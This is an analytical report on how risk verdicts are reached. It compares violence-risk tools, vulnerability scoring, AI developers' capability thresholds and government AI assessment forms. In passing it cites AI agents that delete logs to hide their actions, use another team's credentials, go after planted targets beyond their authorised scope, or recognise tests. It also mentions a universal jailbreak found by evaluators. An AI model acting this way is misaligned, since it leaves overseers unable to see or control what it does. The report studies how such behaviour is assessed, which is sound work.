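Structured professional judgment could lose the benefit of its structure at the summary judgment. If assessors rate 20 items carefully and then decide by instinct, a simple total of the ratings might predict better than their decision.

The main evidence against this fear is a meta-analysis of 113 studies by Guy (2008). According to Palo Alto University, it found that structured judgment predicted violence about as well as actuarial tools, particularly when studies used the assessor's summary judgment instead of the total score. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) compared nine tools across 68 studies and 25,980 people and found no general advantage for either type, but a good match between the tool and the population mattered more than the type of tool.

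However, a 2009 meta-analysis of sexual offending by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial tools improved on unaided judgment by more than structured judgment did, although few studies had compared the two directly. The clear result from Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues concerns total scores, so it supports using a structure but is not evidence for the final summary judgment. The thesis *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* criticizes studies for often leaving out the summary judgment and rarely comparing it with the total from the same assessment.

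Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* is more favorable to structured judgment. Research assistants rated the same files with a structured tool and two actuarial ones. One of the researchers, Stephen Hart, also helped write the structured tool, which calls for some caution. A 2013 analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel found that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. The same would presumably apply to an AI developer testing its own assessment tool.

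Structured judgment and actuarial tools look about equally accurate, and nobody has shown that the discretionary step improves accuracy much. Any argument for including that step therefore has to depend on what a total score cannot provide, such as a management plan or a response to something the items missed.

### Agreement between assessors

Structure seems to produce usable agreement between raters, though less than its advocates sometimes suggest. For the German version of the HCR-20, *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites a median inter-rater reliability of 0.65 (range 0.41 to 0.76). Agreement among the psychiatrists rating chatbots was far lower, never exceeding 0.30, but the two groups judged very different material.

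Results for V-RISK-Y, a Norwegian violence risk screening tool for young people, show how much agreement between raters depends on the cases. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, up to 163 staff members rated three written cases on 12 items and then gave an overall risk level. Agreement was excellent on past violence and on the overall level, but poor on severe mental health symptoms and on suspicion. Among those who gave an overall level, 78% rated the first case high, 88% rated the second high, and 91% rated the third low.

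But two alarming cases are easy to tell apart from a mild one. In an earlier pilot, *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*, nearly all the cases were high-risk, and average agreement was only fair. Staff also struggled to rate relevance, which required knowing the patient better than rating presence did. An AI assessor will have the same difficulty, because it is easier to establish that an agent deleted a log than to decide how much the deletion matters.

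Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues unintentionally showed how much the final step can affect agreement when they graded the nine reviews with ROBIS, a structured tool for judging bias. Raters score four areas, and a problem in any of them normally makes the overall rating "high risk", but a rater may lower it if the review addressed the problem. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.67 before anyone used this discretion. It fell to 0.34 after one rater used it once and the other disagreed. A single disagreement has a large effect with only nine reviews, but the team could see exactly where it arose and discuss it.

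Clearer instructions raised agreement between raters by much more than discretion lowered it. On another structured tool, agreement on several items rose from between 0.23 and 0.43 to between 0.90 and 0.95 after the team clarified the instructions and rated those items again. Some of that gain may have come from raters remembering the earlier discussion.

### Scoring software flaws

Security teams learn of far more flaws in software than they can fix at once, and they have tried both a score and a decision tree for choosing among them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) produces the score. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and each answer has a fixed weight. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formula is:

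Score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. V, X, P and U stand for the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. Together, these four describe how easy the attack is. The result is rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10.

A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit to gain full control scores 9.8, or "critical". The first part of the score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and the second is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. A second assessor might think that the victim must first click on something, which the formula cannot check. The last 0.85 would then become 0.62, and the score would drop to 8.8, which is only "high".

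Such differences are common. Julia Wunder and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently even for widespread types of flaw. When 59 users rated the same flaws again in a follow-up, 68% gave different severity ratings. A formula removes noise from the step of combining answers, but not from the answers themselves.

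CVSS is also not fully actuarial, because its weights reflect how severe experts thought flaws were, not a record of which ones attackers went on to exploit. A points system for AI agents would likewise start with weights based on expert judgment.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. In the version used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the assessor asks whether attackers are already exploiting a software flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could affect the organization's mission and the public. Each combination of answers leads to one of four actions, from "track" to "act". SSVC's developers ran a pilot to test whether analysts using it agreed with one another, but it included too few analysts to show whether the tree works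 better than a score.

SSVC contains no arithmetic, but it is still a formula in Meehl's sense because the same answers always lead to the same action. Anyone can trace how the answers led to that action, and an action is what someone assessing an AI system has to name. Designers of a structured tool for AI who leave the final judgment to the assessor therefore have to justify that choice against using a decision tree as well as against using a score.

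### Whether AI is a special case

The usual argument for using judgment rather than a formula in AI is that there is too little data to fit a formula to outcomes. Nobody has a large set of AI systems that assessors rated and then left alone to see what happened. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, count the missing historical record among the main sources of uncertainty about AI. Fitting a formula to a few dozen incidents would risk the collapse that Mossman measured.

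Scarce outcome data makes it impossible to fit a formula's weights, but a formula with equal weights needs no fitting. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that adding up sensible factors with equal weights often predicts better than experts do. Scarce data also limits experts, who have as little to learn from as a statistician does.

The speed of change is a somewhat better argument for judgment. An agent may get a new model and new tools overnight, while a patient's history of violence stays the same. A formula can't account for a change that isn't among its inputs, but an assessor can ask whether last month's test results still apply. However, her sense of what is normal for an agent also goes out of date, and she is less likely to notice that. A company can check an old formula against new incidents fairly easily, but checking an assessor's old intuition is harder.

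The strongest argument for judgment is that it can handle failures nobody foresaw. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula. AI agents will produce many such exceptions, and few people writing a checklist before 2026 would have included an item for hundreds of agents under test joining an attack on another company. But experts tend to see exceptions too often. The argument therefore supports letting assessors override the formula for a stated reason, which is much narrower than letting them judge every case freely.

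The last argument is that a formula ignores the facts of the individual case. Virginia's Supreme Court took this view in *Lawlor v. Commonwealth* (2013), which Heilbrun and colleagues discuss. A psychologist wanted to testify that a man convicted of murder was unlikely to be violent in prison, partly because of his age, education and work history. The court reasoned that "characteristics alone are not character" and upheld the exclusion of this evidence as "statistical speculation".

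The objection applies equally to unaided judgment, because a fact about a person matters only because of what it has meant in other cases, whether the assessor knows that from a table or from memory. It is weaker still for AI, because testers can copy an agent, put it back in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it deletes the log, which no psychologist can do with a defendant. The count will be misleading if the agent recognizes the test, so someone still has to judge whether the replay was realistic.

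These arguments make a good case against letting a fitted score determine the decision, and for allowing assessors to respond to what the items missed. They do not show that assessors will combine ordinary evidence better than a simple rule would, and so do not justify a tool that leaves the final judgment entirely free.

### The case for numbers

People who want to quantify AI risk also argue that numbers let others find mistakes. For example, in 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. The report stated its assumptions, so critics could dispute them one at a time. The commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. The study also traced much of the danger to small, ordinary failures rather than to the single catastrophic break that regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island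 in 1979 began with such failures.

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to do similar work. They define risk modeling as two linked tasks: laying out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and severe each step is. On this view, a capability score is only an input to the estimate, because it leaves out who would misuse the AI system and against whom. Developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a risk tolerance set in advance.

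In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks for the calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the others change with it. Their worked example is phishing, in which e-mails trick people into giving up passwords or money.

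Here is a toy version with invented numbers. Suppose tests suggest an 80% chance that a model can write much better phishing e-mails than criminals write now, and a 25% chance that criminals can get around its safeguards. If both are true, a typical campaign has a 30% chance of success, and otherwise 10%. If we assume the two conditions are independent, both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%. Then a tester finds a way around the safeguards, and the 25% becomes 90%. The probability that both conditions hold rises to 0.72, and the chance of success to 0.72 × 0.3 + 0.28 × 0.1, or about 24%, which would put the model over the company's threshold if that had been set at 20%.

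Suppose one assessor thinks the 30% should be 20%. Her result is about 17%, which is below the threshold. If two assessors had only called the risk "moderate" and "high", they might have argued at length without discovering that they disagreed about this one number. Jackson and colleagues also want quantitative thresholds because a company can then tell when it is approaching one, which is difficult when the threshold is defined by words like "meaningful".

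The example also shows the method's weakness. The decision depended on a guess, which the calculation made visible but did not improve. The structure of the network is also a judgment, and assessors who agree on every number in the diagram may still reject the diagram. Even if the estimate for each step is reasonable, the diagram may omit something decisive, such as criminals launching many more campaigns once phishing becomes more profitable, or companies improving their defenses.

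Touzet and colleagues accept that precise numbers are not always feasible. They report that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A network seems well worth building for phishing, because companies can count attacks. But if an agent may be hiding its behavior, most of the inputs would be guesses, and a figure such as 17% would look more certain than it is.

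An organization can use both methods rather than choose one in advance. It can have assessors rate the items, apply a simple rule or decision tree to get a default action, and then record a summary judgment with reasons for any departure from the default. If a risk model exists, assessors can treat its estimate as further evidence. Using both methods takes little more effort than using either alone, and it would let the organization compare the rule with the judgment on the same cases, which violence researchers have too often failed to do.

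## How AI developers now decide that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The frameworks set written thresholds, but specialists choose the evidence and argue from it, and executives decide whether a threshold has been crossed. None of the three frameworks uses a formula or decision tree to get from test results to a verdict.

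### From test results to a verdict

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. The third concerns AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they have harmful goals of their own, and have wide access in high-stakes settings.

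The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means that two years of progress at the baseline rate happen in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

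Anthropic's specialists test the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the full report, and the public gets a redacted version. Between reports, a system card gives the verdicts on each new model.

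The policy requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, so the policy doesn't require outside review of a conclusion that a model has not crossed it. The Trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic can invite one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the work in much the same way. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

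Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also sets "alert thresholds" for its tests, which a model is meant to cross before it reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. That conclusion is again a judgment, and outsiders may have little to check it against. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro but withheld many of the results. He found several such gaps in Anthropic's 150-page system card too.

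Much of the judgment enters through the wording of the rules.

| Developer | Wording | What the assessor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help" people make a known weapon | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic | A model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Which of an expert's tasks it may still fail |
| Anthropic | Faster progress is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation | How large a share is substantial |
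| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and how well defended |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk may remain |

Developers' thresholds also cover different dangers. The forum critique *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* points out that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its decisions about them are discretionary. The same hacking ability could therefore lead to a formal verdict at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

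### Claude Opus 5.5 and new weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The decisive evidence was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, had kept that model below CB-2.

The verdict on Opus 5.5 is therefore only as reliable as the verdict on Mythos 5.1. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) also based its overall conclusion on the model not exceeding the capabilities of the company's most capable existing model. Comparing a model with its predecessor saves work and is often sensible, but it allows the same "risk creep" as comparing a model with its rivals, because a series of small steps can cross a threshold without any single step appearing to do so.

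An outsider could not reproduce the verdict by testing the public version of Opus 5.5. Anthropic sells it with biological safeguards, so the tests would largely measure those safeguards rather than what the model could do without them.

Anthropic revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two days before the date on the Opus 4.8 system card, and says the new wording better tracks the danger the company has in mind. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that a model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help people who want such weapons, but now must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and criticizes the system card for calling the change a clarification. He is right about the wording, since a model could help a great deal without replacing an expert, but that does not settle whether the new threshold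 is a better guide to the danger.

The judgment about misalignment is even looser. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low. It raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and kept that rating for Opus 5.5. The underlying argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is a chain of claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers could accept every claim and still disagree about whether the total risk is low.

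### Asking the staff

Anthropic has judged whether a model can do a researcher's job partly by asking its own researchers, because its models had started to reach the top scores on its automated tests.

For its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic surveyed 18 of its 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It asked whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, the threshold at the time, and none said yes. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity had a median of 100% and a mean of 220%.

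For Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), 16 employees judged whether better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The card again reported that none thought it could, although their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. Some had at first given answers suggesting that it could. Anthropic followed up and found that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

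Following up is reasonable, because people do misread questions. But if a company questions only those who say that a model has crossed a threshold, follow-up can only reduce their number. Some of those who say it hasn't may also have misread the question and judged the model against a harder threshold than the one in the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards but thought the process behind it was "breaking down". After *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that the company was still relying on "vibes".

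The change to a threshold about the pace of progress made surveys even less informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model in October 2026 estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, the outside evaluator, considered the answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into the informal Slack polls and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR measured the company's overall pace at around twice the old one.

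### Has the pace of research doubled?

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It said external testing was consistent with this.

Outside support was limited. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It looked for signs that AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and said it was not verifying compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

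METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and published the results on 5 November. Scores on the company's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Applied to the policy's example, that pace would turn a 9-fold yearly gain into a 65-fold one. The confidence interval corresponds to yearly gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold, a range that includes the 81-fold threshold.

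The choice of models affects the result. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The choice of baseline also affects the result. METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

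Even an exact measurement might not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the system card and the policy word it differently. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. Suppose the pace were 2.1 times the baseline, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase of 1.1. The pace would have doubled, and most of the increase would come from AI, which seems to meet the policy's threshold. But AI alone would account for a pace of only 1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.88 times the baseline, so on a literal reading there would be no "AI-attributable 2×".

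Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much a threshold decision can depend on the standard of proof. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

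In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic and METR used much the same evidence and reached similar estimates. Whether the threshold had been crossed in July depends largely on whether a plausible crossing counts as a crossing.

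By October there was a stronger case that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company already appeared to be past it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic promised its own analysis.

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and no outsider could reproduce either side's conclusion.

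### OpenAI's two verdicts on Astra

OpenAI tightened its controls for GPT-6 Astra without waiting to be certain that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack ability. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached this level. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

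OpenAI published the firm verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. The score was weak evidence for either condition, because the flaws were public and Astra might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

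The strongest evidence came from experts who had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the protected area and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. The first condition describes this ability, which a benchmark of known flaws cannot demonstrate.

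Still, the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in detail, but the condition requires "many". OpenAI also summarized "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", a slightly weaker standard. The verdict is believable, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that restricts its own product. But OpenAI reached it by considering everything together, and did not say which of the two conditions was decisive.

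Outsiders could check part of the assessment. The software's makers can confirm the previously unknown flaws, and vetted users with access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities could rerun some of the tests. Ordinary users could not reproduce the published scores, because those do not come from the default version.

OpenAI then judged that the safeguards were good enough for release. When it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and other safeguards would have to catch those. OpenAI did not state in the announcement what refusal rate would have been too low.

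Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, concluded that no developer should make the final decision on release.

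### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision was therefore based on the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behavior by giving models very hard hacking tasks and planting tempting targets around them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. These results made Astra look better, but they do not show how reliable a model has to be. A model that oversteps in one task out of a thousand might be acceptable as a writing assistant but not for managing a company's servers.

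Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that GPT-6 Astra had met or whether OpenAI had become stricter. They also cannot rerun the tests on an unreleased model unless OpenAI gives them access. Holding back a model is reassuring, but that decision is as hard to check as a decision to release one.

### Who has to prove what

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company applies safeguards unless someone has shown that the model is below the threshold. If an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, the company would apply safeguards under this rule, but not under one that required someone to show that the model had crossed it.

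The two rules also have opposite defaults when evidence is missing. When a model gets every question right on a test, the test can no longer show that the model falls short of the threshold. Under the precautionary rule, the company must then show this another way or accept the safeguards. Under the other rule, an uninformative test does not change the model's status.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds in order to keep its standard safeguards. Under the current policy, the research threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic determines that it is. The policy still uses the word "plausible", but it applies the word to whether automation caused the pace to double, not to whether the pace has doubled. Under the older rule, a private admission that the pace had plausibly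 doubled would have made it very hard to argue that the models were far from the threshold.

The precautionary rule depends on what counts as ruling something out, because nobody can exclude every possibility. If assessors are too strict, they will treat every new model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI moved some way in that direction with High, its lower level for cyberattack ability. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. This is prudent, but a threshold that every model is presumed to have crossed no longer helps tell models apart. How much doubt should be enough depends on how much harm would come from wrongly treating a model as over the threshold, and how much from wrongly treating it as under.

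### Why developers keep discretion

In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It also no longer promises to meet its strictest recommendations regardless of what rivals do, because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

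The company admits that this has a drawback, since developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the policy's basic design principle, which means outsiders have to trust the company.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defending the company's secrecy about its research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

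These are good reasons for changing tests as models change and for keeping some results private, but much weaker reasons for leaving the standard of proof open. Anthropic could keep every technical detail secret and still declare in advance whether a plausible doubling counts as a doubling. It has reworded the research threshold twice since February, in April and July, and concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Rewording a vague threshold may well improve it, but when the same people reword and apply it, they ought to record what the verdict would have been under the old wording, so that others can tell whether the model or the threshold has changed.

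## Assessment forms and checklists that already exist for AI systems

Developers' frameworks do not specify how an assessor should get from the evidence to a verdict. Government agencies, academics and an American policy group have published forms that specify more of the steps. Each form has parts that would be needed in a tool for deciding whether a running agent has misbehaved badly enough to restrict it, though none was designed for that purpose.

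### Australia's threshold assessment

The Digital Transformation Agency, which issues the Australian government's policy on AI, has a two-part form for government bodies that want to use AI. Officials complete the first part, a threshold assessment, for every use the policy covers. They complete the second part only if the first shows more than a low risk. The policy gives agencies until 15 December 2026 to comply.

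An assessing officer rates eight risks. Two concern security, and the others are reduced access to public services, discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people, businesses or the environment, loss of privacy, and damage to public confidence in the government. For each risk, she chooses a likelihood and one of five levels of consequence, from "insignificant" to "severe", looks up the resulting rating in a table and writes down her reasons. Under *3. Inherent risk assessment*, officers who are unsure or disagree about a rating must choose the higher one, and the highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating.

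Under *4. Threshold assessment outcome*, if the rating is medium or higher, the officer must complete the full assessment, change the system's scope or function until the rating is low, or abandon the project. An approving officer reviews her recommendation.

The pilot version, *3. Threshold assessment*, had the same rule for doubtful ratings, but it let officers count planned safeguards when rating the risk. Officers now rate the risk with only existing or standard controls in place, so a planned safeguard can no longer exempt a project from the full assessment.

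The agency's *Appendix* describes all five levels of consequence in detail, but a single description often combines several things, which makes the levels hard to apply. For example, under security risks arising from the AI system itself, "insignificant" covers problems that staff promptly find and fix, with no adverse effect, while "moderate" covers features that allow unintended access. The server agent that used another team's password gained unintended access but did no damage, so an officer could defend either level. The deleted log is even harder to place, because none of the eight risks is about a system hiding what it has done.

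Using the highest of eight ratings also magnifies small errors. Suppose all eight risks are really low, but an officer has a 10% chance of mistakenly rating each one medium. If her mistakes are independent, she will rate all eight low with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%, and send the project to a full assessment 57% of the time. Two such officers would agree on any single risk 82% of the time, but would agree on whether the project needs a full assessment only 51% of the time. This is tolerable when a false alarm only leads to some extra paperwork, but would be much less tolerable if the same rule decided whether to shut a system down.

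Staff from 21 agencies tried a draft of the form in late 2024, according to the agency's *Findings and recommendations*. In more than half of the survey responses, participants rated the process useful, but *Context, data and rationale*, another part of the pilot report, says they found it challenging to rate the risks. The positive ratings are a good sign, but a survey cannot show whether two officers would rate the same project the same way.

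New South Wales now uses a spreadsheet that sets an AI system's risk category automatically, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. It replaces what the state's Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", and the office says it cuts the work from days to less than 30 minutes. Any public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information counts as high-risk. Like the scoring formula for software flaws, the spreadsheet still depends on how officials answer its questions.

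### A framework for police, courts and prisons

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) is for agencies that are considering buying an AI system or already use one, such as software that advises judges on bail. An assessment team first answers six questions about unacceptable uses, such as whether the system makes detention decisions without the possibility of substantial human review. If any answer is yes and nobody can fix the problem, the agency should not use the system.

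The team then classifies the risk as low or substantial with the help of eight yes-or-no questions, and a single yes makes "substantial" the likely answer. It also classifies the opportunity, meaning the expected benefit, by considering performance, the quality of the evidence, support from the people involved and cost. When these four conflict, the team uses its "collective judgment" and records which it weighted most heavily. The two classifications together lead to a recommended action:

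- For low risk and substantial opportunity, deploy with basic safeguards.
- For substantial risk and substantial opportunity, deploy only with extra safeguards and written approval from the head of the agency.
- For low risk and low opportunity, do a cost-benefit analysis first.
- For substantial risk and low opportunity, generally avoid the system.

The council is unusually open about preferring too many safeguards to too few. It explains that "substantial" risk might start at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, so that agencies apply the extra safeguards even to moderately risky systems. Including the benefits is also sensible, because restricting a useful system means losing some of them, and a list of dangers leaves out that loss.

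In *Appendix C*, the council adds five questions about complexity. Can operators trace each step the system takes? Does the same input always produce the same output? Does the system use only structured data, as opposed to free text, images or audio? Can the agency fully test it before deployment? Is its logic fixed? Each can be answered "yes, completely", "partially" or "no or with great difficulty". The team does not add up the answers, but a complex system calls for independent validation and continued testing. For a simple points formula for bail, all five answers would be yes. For almost any agent built on a language model, most would be no, so the questions can distinguish agents from simpler software but not safe agents from dangerous ones.

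The part closest to an intervention threshold is the list of events in *Appendix H* that require a new assessment of a system already in use:

- An update changes how the system works.
- The agency applies it to a new purpose or population.
- It behaves unexpectedly or its performance gets worse.
- Someone identifies bias or another threat to people's rights.
- The relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

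The server agent's deletion of the log would count as unexpected behavior, so someone would have to reassess the agent. An advantage is that they wouldn't first have to settle the harder question of how serious the deletion was.

The steps after the trigger are weaker. The appendix assigns the new assessment to the vendor, who may lose a contract if it goes badly, although the council wants independent validation of substantial-risk systems. An agency must stop a system immediately if the team reclassifies it as prohibited. But the questions about prohibited uses mostly concern the system's purpose and people's rights, so this rule alone would not stop an agent with a legitimate purpose and a bad record.

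The council announced case studies for later in 2026. These could show agencies how to use the framework, but testing its reliability would require separate teams to classify the same systems independently.

### Estimating risk in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of events is to end in disaster. The adapted method comes as a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

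Assessors using the workbook start from a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. The list helps them find hazards they might otherwise miss, and they then work out scenarios in which each hazard leads to harm. For each risk, they use reference examples to choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning. The workbook combines these estimates into a report card, which decision-makers consider together with other evidence and their own criteria for acceptable risk.

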